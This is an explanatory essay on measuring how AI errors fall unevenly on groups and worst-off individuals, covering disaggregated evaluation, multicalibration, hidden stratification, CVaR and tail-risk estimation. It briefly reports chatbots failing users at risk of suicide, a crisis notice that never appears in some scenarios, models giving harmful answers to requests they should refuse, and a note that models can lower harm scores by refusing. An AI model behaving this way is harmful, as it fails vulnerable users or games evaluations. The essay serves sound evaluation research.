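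OpenAI also reported that the updated GPT-5 model followed the company's policies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, and in 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems, up from 27%. For each test, OpenAI chose more than 1,000 conversations in which earlier models were likely to go wrong. It warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic, so the 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm cannot be applied to the 1.2 million users at risk of suicide.

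OpenAI estimated that the update cut the rate of policy-breaking responses in real conversations by 65% in both categories. A relative reduction does not show how many bad responses remain. If ChatGPT still failed 1% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week, or 1,200 at 0.1%. To set a tolerable error rate for these conversations, OpenAI would need to measure how often ChatGPT fails in them during real use.

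It would also need to define what counts as a failure. The clinicians who judged the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a measured failure rate of 1% or 5% depends heavily on whose judgement the evaluator uses.

Later versions did not improve steadily. In OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1, the model's faster version scored 0.883 on difficult mental health conversations, down from 0.944 for its predecessor, which means the failure rate roughly doubled from 5.6% to 11.7%. Scores for harassment and non-violent crime improved. OpenAI called the drop a slight regression and pointed out that the model still did better than the August 2025 version.

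OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. It gives no new estimate of how many users are affected. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor on all the safety tests, but repeats that error rates on these hard cases do not represent average use.

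In the test of ChatGPT Health, a safeguard worked erratically in such cases. In one scenario, a user described suicidal thoughts and a method. The service displayed its crisis notice in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 versions with them. In two other scenarios with an identified method, the notice never appeared. The written advice was more reliable. It recommended too little urgency in only one of 64 responses to the clear-cut psychiatric cases.

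### People whom every system fails

Someone who gets a bad answer might rephrase the question or try another product. The asthma scenario suggests that rephrasing may not help, since ChatGPT Health underrated the attack in 28 of 32 versions. The study by Toups and colleagues casts doubt on switching products. It also examined models that diagnose skin disease from photos, and found that the pattern of shared failures differed by skin tone in a way that dermatologists' failures did not.

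Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with a similar design had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

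A patient who checks one chatbot's advice against another's may therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation. More accurate models make fewer mistakes in total, but the remaining ones may increasingly fall on the same questions, so people who ask those questions couldn't get a correct answer by trying another chatbot. Kim and colleagues used exam questions and a simulated hiring task, so how often this happens to real users is unknown.

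### Causes and remedies

Uneven errors have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

If a developer has too little data on a group, collecting more should help. Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition systems made about twice as many errors on Black speakers as on white speakers, even when both said exactly the same phrases, which suggests the systems had too little training on how Black speakers sound. In other cases, a lack of data cannot explain the errors. The chest X-ray dataset has more than five times as many front-to-back images as back-to-front ones, yet the model misses more enlarged hearts in the front-to-back images.

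A *label that measures the wrong thing* is harder to notice. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients tended to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they received less care, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

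More data would have made this algorithm better at predicting costs without making it fairer. An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the problem, because its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to change the label, so that the algorithm predicted health as well as cost, the disparity shrank by 84%. Chatbots may have a similar problem. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If so, the label measures whether raters approve of an answer, although the developer wanted to measure whether it is true.

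Some people's *inputs are less informative*. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in 66% of responses when the prompt included test results, vital signs and examination findings, but in only 5% when it did not. Nearly all the other responses recommended care the patients did not need, a burden that would fall mostly on people without access to tests. Weak writing can have the same effect if it leaves out details. More training data will not supply information that is missing from a particular case, so the system needs to ask a follow-up question, request a second X-ray from the other side, or pass the case to a person.

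Other *cases are inherently harder*. An asthma attack that is getting worse has less obvious signs than a stroke. Test results made little difference, as the service underrated the attack in 13 of 16 responses with them and 15 of 16 without. For the diabetic emergency, it did worse with test results. Until a better model is available, the developer can lower the threshold for sending such patients to an emergency department, though some will then go needlessly.

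The studies of patients' identity and tone suggest that errors can also fall unevenly because a model responds to details that should not matter, even when it has the relevant facts. Developers can test for this with several versions of the same case, and can train the model to answer them consistently. Deleting personal details is risky, because age, sex or ethnicity sometimes affects a patient's real risk, as in the diabetes example.

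A developer can often identify the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a group's error rate keeps falling as its share of the training data grows, the model needs more data from that group. If the scores look accurate but disagree with an independent measure, such as the number of chronic illnesses, the label is probably the problem. If more detailed information about the same cases removes the errors, the inputs were the problem. If experienced doctors with the same information make the same mistakes, a better model may not help much.

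## Which groups and situations should be measured separately?

A developer can look for the cause of a gap in error rates only after someone has measured it, and that requires choosing which people and conditions to compare. If the list of groups is too short, the average hides a badly served group, but with a very long list, some groups will look badly served by chance.

### Choices in a disaggregated evaluation

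Barocas and colleagues set out the choices involved in designing a disaggregated evaluation, using systems that analyse faces as their main example. An evaluator first needs to decide its purpose. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps that deserve attention, while a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to rule out other explanations. That is hard, so they regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

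The result also depends on who evaluates the system. A developer understands its components and can test them before release. Outsiders can usually see only the outputs, but they may think of groups the developer overlooked, and the public may trust their findings more. Some people in those groups do not want anyone to record their race or gender, even for a test meant to help them.

An evaluator can divide people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and glasses. Social categories matter because they are often linked to disadvantage, but guessing someone's category from a photo can be both wrong and offensive. Observable properties are easier to record and may be closer to the technical cause of errors, but they are less useful for showing whether a disadvantaged group gets worse service. Conditions such as lighting also matter. Poor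 lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photos would miss that gap.

Existing datasets are cheap but may contain few members of the group in question. Women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one standard face dataset and 4.4% of another, so *Gender Shades* used a new dataset of photos of members of six national parliaments. Records of a system's use reflect real conditions but often don't show which group each person belongs to. Recruiting volunteers solves both problems but costs much more. Any of these sources can also leave out the worst failures. If an evaluator tests face identification only on photos in which the software has already detected a face, the results exclude everyone whose face it failed to detect.

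The evaluator must also choose which errors to measure, because different errors harm different people. When a face scanner controls entry to a workplace, a false match may expose the employer to theft, while a false rejection keeps an employee from working. A test that measures only one kind of error would miss differences between groups in the other.

### How teams choose groups in practice

US lenders have worked under anti-discrimination law for nearly 50 years, so they are a good place to see what teams do in practice. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a team responsible for checking compliance with the law. But one engineer said firms tested mostly for race and sex because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing", although the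 law covers several other characteristics. Lenders were wary of asking customers about race, and many estimated it with a method based on surnames after a regulator indicated that they could.

The interviewees described no standard test. One lawyer's institution considered a model low-risk if it did not worsen the gaps between groups in past default rates. A model could pass that test and still reproduce past unfairness. Some interviewees were the researchers' own contacts, so the sample may not be typical. The regulator has since removed liability for unintended disparities from its main credit rule, which may give lenders less reason to test.

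Teams in other fields seem to choose narrowly too. *I think this is fair* (2025) says the usual practice is to compare groups, often by a single attribute such as gender. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), teams commonly pick one metric, often because of a legal requirement or habit, and apply it to every attribute. Legal categories are a sensible starting point, but they would not have identified the asthma cases that ChatGPT Health underrated.

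### Why single attributes are not enough

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating some combinations of race and sex very differently. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A classifier that flags all Black men and all white women, and nobody else, flags half of each race and half of each sex.

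Less extreme numbers produce the same effect. In this invented example, each of the four combinations contains 1,000 people who should not be flagged. The table shows the share of them that the system flags anyway.

| False positive rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| White | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The system would meet a tolerance of 12% for each race and each sex, yet Black men and white women face nine times the risk that Black women and white men do. The British police software had a similar gap between Black women and Black men, which could not be seen in its overall rate for Black people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial gaps between groups defined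 by more than one attribute.

Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations when every attribute is specified, and 59,048 groups if some can be left unspecified. An evaluator also cannot demand equal treatment for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier has a 100% error rate on the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define from people's attributes.

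"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding the group with the worst fairness violation is equivalent to a learning problem, roughly that of training a second model to predict from people's attributes whom the first one treats differently. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary machine learning often works well enough. In the paper's experiment on a real crime dataset, the trained classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across all groups that a weighted combination of 18 attributes could define.

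### Multicalibration

Another response is to correct the scores. Calibration within groups usually covers a few large groups and can hide unfairness inside them. For example, a lender could give every member of a group the group's average risk of default. The scores would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but its most reliable borrowers would look riskier than they are.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose *multicalibration*, which requires scores to be calibrated, within a chosen margin, for every group in a large collection. The groups can overlap, and a rule that uses the available data must be able to identify their members. The procedure is roughly as follows:

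1. Start with any model's scores and a collection of groups, including the whole population.
2. In each group, take the people with the same score and compare that score with the share of them who turn out positive.
3. If the two differ by more than the margin, change those people's score to the actual share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no difference exceeds the margin.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of a disease for each of 1,000 people, and 100 of them develop it. The score is right on average, but it is too low for the 200 smokers, 40 of whom develop the disease, so the procedure raises their score to 20%. That leaves only the 800 non-smokers with a score of 10%. Since 60 of them, or 7.5%, develop the disease, the next round lowers their score to 7.5%.

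The process must end because each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. If a correction moves the scores of a share g of the population by d, to the correct average for those people, the mean squared error falls by g × d². The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections has a limit. This also explains why multicalibration, unlike many fairness requirements, barely reduces accuracy.

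The guarantee depends on the data. If the recorded outcomes are biased, the procedure will match the scores to those biased outcomes, so it would not have helped the patients when an algorithm used their medical costs to judge their health needs. It also cannot protect a group that the data do not identify, such as smokers if nobody recorded who smokes.

The guarantee also excludes very small groups, because the procedure needs enough members to estimate a group's actual risk. The basic version checks every group in turn, so its running time grows with the number of groups, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that this can't be avoided in general.

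Multicalibration does not equalise error rates. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so accurate scores may produce more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that lowering those scores to equalise the rates would be wrong.

### Groups nobody listed

Sometimes the people a system fails share a feature that nobody thought to record. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the AUC of a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

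A model for detecting collapsed lungs had an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain. Patients with drains made up 80% of the cases, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on people whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on a diagnosis.

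Experts can also list subtypes before testing. When a radiologist labelled the fractures in a set of hip X-rays by type, a model that missed 1.9% of all fractures was found to miss 10% of the subtle ones, though the 10% figure is based on only 38 images. An expert's list includes only the subtypes they think of, while someone reading through the model's mistakes has to notice a pattern and can easily miss a rare one.

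### Automated searches and how well they hold up

A computer can search for such groups without being given a list of them. A typical program converts each image into numbers that describe its features, groups similar images into clusters, and ranks the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person then looks for what the images in a bad cluster have in common. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed lung cases, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that a reviewer could spot. The same method failed to separate bone X-rays with metal implants from those without.

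Bissoto and colleagues used a more advanced version of this method on their model for detecting enlarged hearts. They formed 15 clusters from one set of images and tested the model on separate images from the same dataset. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, and in 11 of the 15 it differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. It also differed significantly in 8 of the 17 groups defined by recorded information, such as age or race. In one cluster, associated with men with a high body mass index, the model missed about 90% of enlarged hearts. A hospital could send such patients to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

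Some of these gaps arise from the method, because it groups images partly by the model's scores. In the cluster with the lowest accuracy, the model flagged almost everyone, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts and wrongly flagged 98% of the normal ones. That was the only cluster in which the AUC differed significantly. Other clusters had no clear explanation. Two of them had similar recorded features, but the share of enlarged hearts the model detected differed by 24 percentage points between them.

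Clustering can also miss real problems. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train neural networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image. A search that relies on a network's internal features may therefore overlook failures caused by that variation.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search patient records for groups in which a model performs differently. Their program repeatedly splits patients by the characteristic for which predicted and actual outcomes diverge most clearly, and stops when no remaining difference is statistically significant. In simulations with 1,000 patients, it reported a nonexistent difference about 5% of the time and detected a large flaw 94% of the time. When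 the flaw was small, it identified the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to six models that predict deaths after a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models looked similar overall, but one substantially underestimated deaths in a group of 5,013 patients outside the US and overestimated them in a group of 5,993 US patients. When they measured the gaps again on patients they had set aside, the new estimates correlated strongly with the original ones, especially after they excluded groups of fewer than 50.

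These results suggest that the findings often hold up on new cases from the same source. But Neher and Wolfson report correlations, not how many findings recurred, and neither team tested its groups at a new hospital. A search also makes many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. A developer should therefore treat a group found this way as a hypothesis and test it on fresh data.

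### When a gap is not a fault in the model

Even when a gap between groups recurs on new data, the trait that defines the groups may not be its cause. Earlier studies had found that models detected collapsed lungs unequally well in men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced most of this gap to chest drains. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung in one dataset, drains appeared in 23% of men's but only 15% of women's, so a model that relies on drains makes different mistakes for each sex. When the researchers tested the model on men and women with equal shares of drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A developer who knew only about the gap might have collected more X-rays of the sex with worse results, which would not have fixed the problem.

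A model can perform differently across groups without being at fault. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor, which gives everyone the most accurate risk estimate the available information allows, will generally perform differently across groups if the data accurately reflect real differences between them, such as unequal health.

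They propose comparing performance again after matching the groups on whatever might explain the gap. In the earlier example of two groups with perfectly accurate scores, half of group B but a fifth of group A had a high risk. If an evaluator gives more weight to A's high-risk members, so that they count for half of the group as they do in B, A's false positive rate rises from 17% to 45%, the same as B's.

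What to match on depends on how the groups differ:

| How the groups differ | Matching that removes the best predictor's gap |
|---|---|
| Their members have different features, but people with the same features have the same risk | Features |
| People with the same features have different risks | Scores, if the predictor takes group into account |
| The condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Whether people have the condition, if the predictor ignores group |
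| The condition is equally common but looks different | Scores, if the predictor takes group into account |

An evaluator therefore needs a causal account of the data before choosing a comparison. Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data, comparing groups by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's features explained much of the gaps between groups in how well the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not the gaps in how well it predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other features were related to insurance coverage differently across groups.

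Matching can also hide a fault. Once the same share of men and women have drains, the lung model performs about equally well for both sexes, but it still performs poorly for untreated patients of either sex. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a very poor model can pass such a test, because the test only checks whether predictions are equally good for people with the same features.

Both the plain and the matched comparison can fail if the data leave people out in a biased way. For example, if doctors X-ray one group only when its symptoms are severe, the test data will contain few of that group's mild cases, and a model could miss most mild cases in that group without either comparison showing a gap. Matching cannot restore patients who are not in the data, so the evaluator has to find out how people were selected.

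## How can harm to the worst-off be measured without naming groups first?

Comparing groups reveals harm only if the people harmed make up a large part of some group, whether an expert listed that group or a search found it. An evaluator can instead rank everyone by the risk they face and examine those at highest risk, whatever groups they belong to.

### Conditional value at risk

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average risk among the worst-off stated share of people, comes from finance, where investors use it to describe how much they would lose on average in the worst outcomes. In this invented example, a system makes one decision about each of 100 people:

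| People | Risk of an error | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 |
| All 100 | 1.01% on average | 1.01 |

The worst-off 5% are the two people at 20% risk and any three of those at 2%. Their average risk is (2 × 20% + 3 × 2%) / 5 = 9.2%. The worst-off 10% have an average risk of (2 × 20% + 8 × 2%) / 10 = 5.6%. As the worst-off share grows from 2% to 100%, CVaR falls from 20%, the highest risk anyone faces, to the overall average of 1.01%.

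In general, let a be the chosen share and let q(t) be the risk of the person a fraction t of the way down the ranking, starting from the highest risk. Then

CVaR = (1/a) × ∫₀ᵃ q(t) dt

In the example, no group with at least 5% of the people can have an average risk above 9.2%, because the five people with the highest risks form the worst possible group of that size. From the overall error rate of 1.01% alone, the formula r ≤ R/s gives a much weaker limit of 20.2% for a group with 5% of the people.

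A related measure, *value at risk*, is the lowest risk faced by anyone in the chosen share. For the worst-off 5% in the example it is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the two people at highest risk faced a 100% risk. A limit on value at risk would therefore not protect them.

### Why yes-or-no errors need an extra step

A test shows whether the system got each case right, but not how likely it was to go wrong. Treating every error as a risk of 100% and every correct decision as a risk of zero therefore can't show whether risk is concentrated on some people. Suppose the system makes 101 errors in a test on 10,000 people. The worst-off 5% are then 500 people, including all 101 who got an error, so their average risk is 20.2%. Any other system with 101 errors would get the same result, whether its errors fell at random or all hit one small group.

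*Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves the general rule for yes-or-no errors:

CVaR over outcomes = overall error rate / chosen share, up to a maximum of 100%

This number only restates the overall error rate, although it looks like a measure of how the worst-off fare. A developer who used it to choose between models would pick the one with the fewest errors, but could not use it to distinguish between models that had all reached the 100% maximum.

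To learn anything new, an evaluator must estimate individual risk. If the system makes many decisions about the same person, that person's own error rate provides an estimate. Otherwise the evaluator has to pool people with similar attributes, and the result depends on which attributes the records contain. In the example, an evaluator who knows nothing about the 100 people must assign each the average risk, which makes the CVaR 1.01% for any share. An evaluator who knows the attributes that distinguish the three groups will find the true 9.2% for the worst-off 5%. If the records contain so many attributes that each description fits only one person, the evaluator again has only yes-or-no outcomes and gets 20.2%.

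### Worst-case subpopulations

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a way to estimate harm to the worst-off without naming groups first. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share of people. The *worst-case subpopulation performance* is the highest average loss in any group that those attributes can define and that contains at least that share. The *loss* measures how bad each mistake is. For yes-or-no errors, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the error rate.

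This is the CVaR of individual risk, given the chosen attributes. Unlike the search by Kearns and colleagues, it does not require a simple rule that defines the group. The estimate has two stages, training a second model and then measuring the people it picks out:

1. Split the test data into two parts. On one part, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from people's attributes.
2. On the other part, use the second model to pick the worst-off 5%, or whatever share the evaluator has chosen, and average their predicted losses.
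3. Correct this average by adding the average difference between those people's actual and predicted losses.
4. Swap the two parts, repeat, and average the results.

After the correction, the estimate is roughly the actual average loss among the people the second model picked. The second model learned from different data, so it cannot have picked these people because of chance losses in the data used to measure them. But if it fails to identify the worst-off people, the estimate will tend to be too low and the system will look safer than it is. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, provided that the second model improves quickly enough. Their bounds on the estimate's error are wider when the worst-off are defined as a smaller share of people.

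An evaluator who finds it hard to choose a share can instead choose the highest acceptable average risk, and ask how small a group can be before its risk might exceed that limit. Li and colleagues call the answer a *certificate of robustness*. These are the certificates for the 100 people in the example:

| Highest acceptable average risk | Smallest share at which every group is within the limit |
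|---|---|
| 20% | Any share |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 11.3% |
| 2% | 34% |

A smaller certificate is better. The 34% in the last row means that a group containing about a third of the people could have an average risk above 2%, even though the overall average is about 1%.

Li and colleagues tried the method on four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients, using data on 4,788 patients. They suggest 5% as a suitable share for these data because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up about that much. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, both on average and for the worst-off 5%. But all four models had a far higher average loss for the worst-off than for patients overall, up to six times as high.

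They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, all about 60% accurate on images from 2013 or earlier. On the hardest of these images, the model with the lowest average loss did much worse than one based on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. For Africa, the region where all four were least accurate, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%.

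The worst-case measure thus predicted which model would hold up best on later images, while the average did not. However, this was a single comparison of four models, and the CLIP-based model's much broader training may explain both results. The estimated worst-case losses also rose sharply when Li and colleagues added each image's correct answer to the attributes. An evaluator who reports a worst-case figure should therefore state which attributes it is based on.

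### Averaging over the worst-off named groups

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, use CVaR differently. Their method still requires named groups, but it offers a compromise between judging a system by its average and by its worst group. The evaluator calculates each group's average loss, then averages the highest losses over a chosen share of the groups. With ten equal-sized groups and a share of 20%, the result is the average for the two worst-off groups. A share of 10% or less gives the worst-group error, and a share of 100% gives the overall average. They connect these extremes with the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, and the economist John Harsanyi, who favoured the best average.

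They also set out seven conditions that such a measure should meet. One is that the measure must not get worse if no group's risk rises. Some plausible scores violate this condition. Suppose two groups of equal size both have an error rate of 10%, and a developer scores the system by adding the gap between the groups to their average rate. The gap is zero, so the score is 10. If one group's rate falls to zero, the average drops to 5% but the gap grows to 10 points, so the score rises to 15 even though nobody is worse off. CVaR cannot rise unless some group's risk rises.

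Another condition requires unequal risks to score worse than equal risks with the same average. A third prevents an evaluator from improving the score just by dividing people into finer groups. These conditions guarantee that the score responds sensibly to changes in risk, but they don't show how accurately a test has measured each group's risk or how well the system will treat new users. Developers can also train a model to minimise the measure.

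### Guarantees from a limited test

Any figure from a test could be too low by chance. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate an upper limit on the true value that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The method sorts the test losses by size and works out how much worse the true distribution of losses could plausibly be. An evaluator can then use this pessimistic distribution to calculate upper limits on the average loss, value at risk and CVaR.

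All these limits hold simultaneously with the chosen confidence, so a regulator could ask for a different measure after the test without invalidating the result. The method works for any model and any distribution of losses. It can also cover several possible thresholds at once, which lets the developer pick the best one afterward but makes the limits wider. The main assumption is that the test cases are a random sample of those the system will handle.

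The upper bounds on losses in the worst cases can be loose. In a test of software that recognises objects in photos, the tightest bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207. A method designed only for the average gave a much tighter bound of 0.055, for an actual average loss of 0.048. When the CVaR bound is this loose, a system could fail to meet a maximum allowed CVaR even if its true CVaR was well below it. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also notes that the method of Snell and colleagues often overestimates risk.

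*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the method to the instructions that developers write for language models. A developer tests several candidate instructions and keeps those with an acceptable upper limit on a measure such as the average loss in the worst 15% of cases.

The guarantee covers the losses in individual cases, not the risk each person faces. It is informative when losses vary by degree, as when software recognises some of the objects in a photo and misses others. When each case is either right or wrong, CVaR again depends only on the overall error rate. A developer who wants to protect particular groups can run the method separately for each, as Snell and colleagues did for families in two financial situations.

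### The worst answers from language models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare eleven language models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three AI models graded each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and a formula combined the grades into one harm score. CVaR here is the average harm score on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

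| Model | Average score, all prompts | Average score, worst 5% | Share of total score from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

The scores published by Abhishek and colleagues do not support their claim that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold on their worst prompts. Among models whose averages are within 10% of each other, scores on the worst prompts differ by at most about 13%. The two measures rank the eleven models in the same order, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places.

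Harm is concentrated in a smaller share of prompts for the better models. The worst 5% of prompts account for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score but only a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. If this holds more generally, averages will become less informative about the remaining harm as models improve. These shares are rough because the scores are meant for ranking answers and do not measure actual harm.

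The grades are open to doubt because two of the three graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and because a model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer. The results also describe prompts rather than people, so the worst 5% of prompts might come from a few users or from almost everyone.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

Language models often answer the same request differently each time, so a single good answer does not show that the risk is low. But evaluators can repeat a request many times to measure its individual risk directly, without pooling it with similar requests.

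*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer.

Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a statistical method called *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, and give each answer a weight to correct for this:

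weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the altered model

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers divided by the total number of answers. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to give each of them, so each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would usually have contained no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

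Harmless changes of wording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so two people who ask for the same thing may face very different risks. A developer can measure the risks for a sample of requests and use them to predict the highest risk in real use. If one request in 1,000 has a risk above some limit, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 requests exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Such predictions work only if the sample resembles real use.

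The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. It also relies on another AI model to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with small models that do not reason before answering.

### Floors and ceilings over several tries

A simpler approach is to ask each question a few times and count only the worst answer, as one of the scores in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, does. Many other tests count a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds, which measures the model's ceiling rather than its floor. Comparing the two shows how errors are distributed. Both of these invented chatbots answer 90% of questions correctly on a single try:

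| | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a right answer on every question | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% |

A wide gap between floor and ceiling means that a chatbot may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next, while a narrow gap means that it gets the same questions wrong every time. Someone who can recognise a bad answer may prefer the first chatbot, because asking again usually helps. The floor matters more to someone who acts on the first answer.

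*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both the ceiling and the floor on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in sets of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They succeeded at least once on every set (the ceiling), but were consistently right on only 86% of sets on average (the floor). If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all four would succeed 89% of the time, so most of the best models' failures look like occasional slips on questions they can usually answer. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

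Even so, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions that depend on interpreting an image, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. A blind person who relies on a chatbot to describe pictures would face more errors than the overall score suggests.

### Label noise, scattered people and the choice of share

Any measure that focuses on the worst cases is sensitive to mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong for 50 of 10,000 cases and the system makes 50 real errors on the others, half of its apparent errors may be false. One response is to exclude the most extreme cases as outliers, and Snell and colleagues give this as a reason to use value at risk. But this can exclude the people who need protection. In the example of 100 people, excluding the top 2% would remove the two who face a 20% risk.

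Checking the worst cases by hand is a better remedy, and it is practical because there are few of them. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the other cases, since correcting only apparent errors would make the system look better than it is. Pooling similar people also helps, because random mistakes in the answer key then have little effect on which group looks worst. Pooling does not help if the key is systematically wrong about one group.

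The worst-off 5% may also have nothing obvious in common. They might include some older patients with kidney disease, young people with a rare mutation and people with incomplete records. Such people cannot easily organise or complain together, and a developer may not know what to fix. But an error harms them just as much as it would if they formed a familiar group. Li and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their method can detect harm from combinations of attributes nobody thought to list.

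CVaR is a poor test for discrimination, however. Suppose half of a system's users are women with a 1.2% risk and half are men with a 0.8% risk. The average risk for the worst-off 5% is then 1.2%, close to the overall rate of 1%, even though women face a risk 50% higher than men's. An evaluator still has to compare men and women directly to find this gap.

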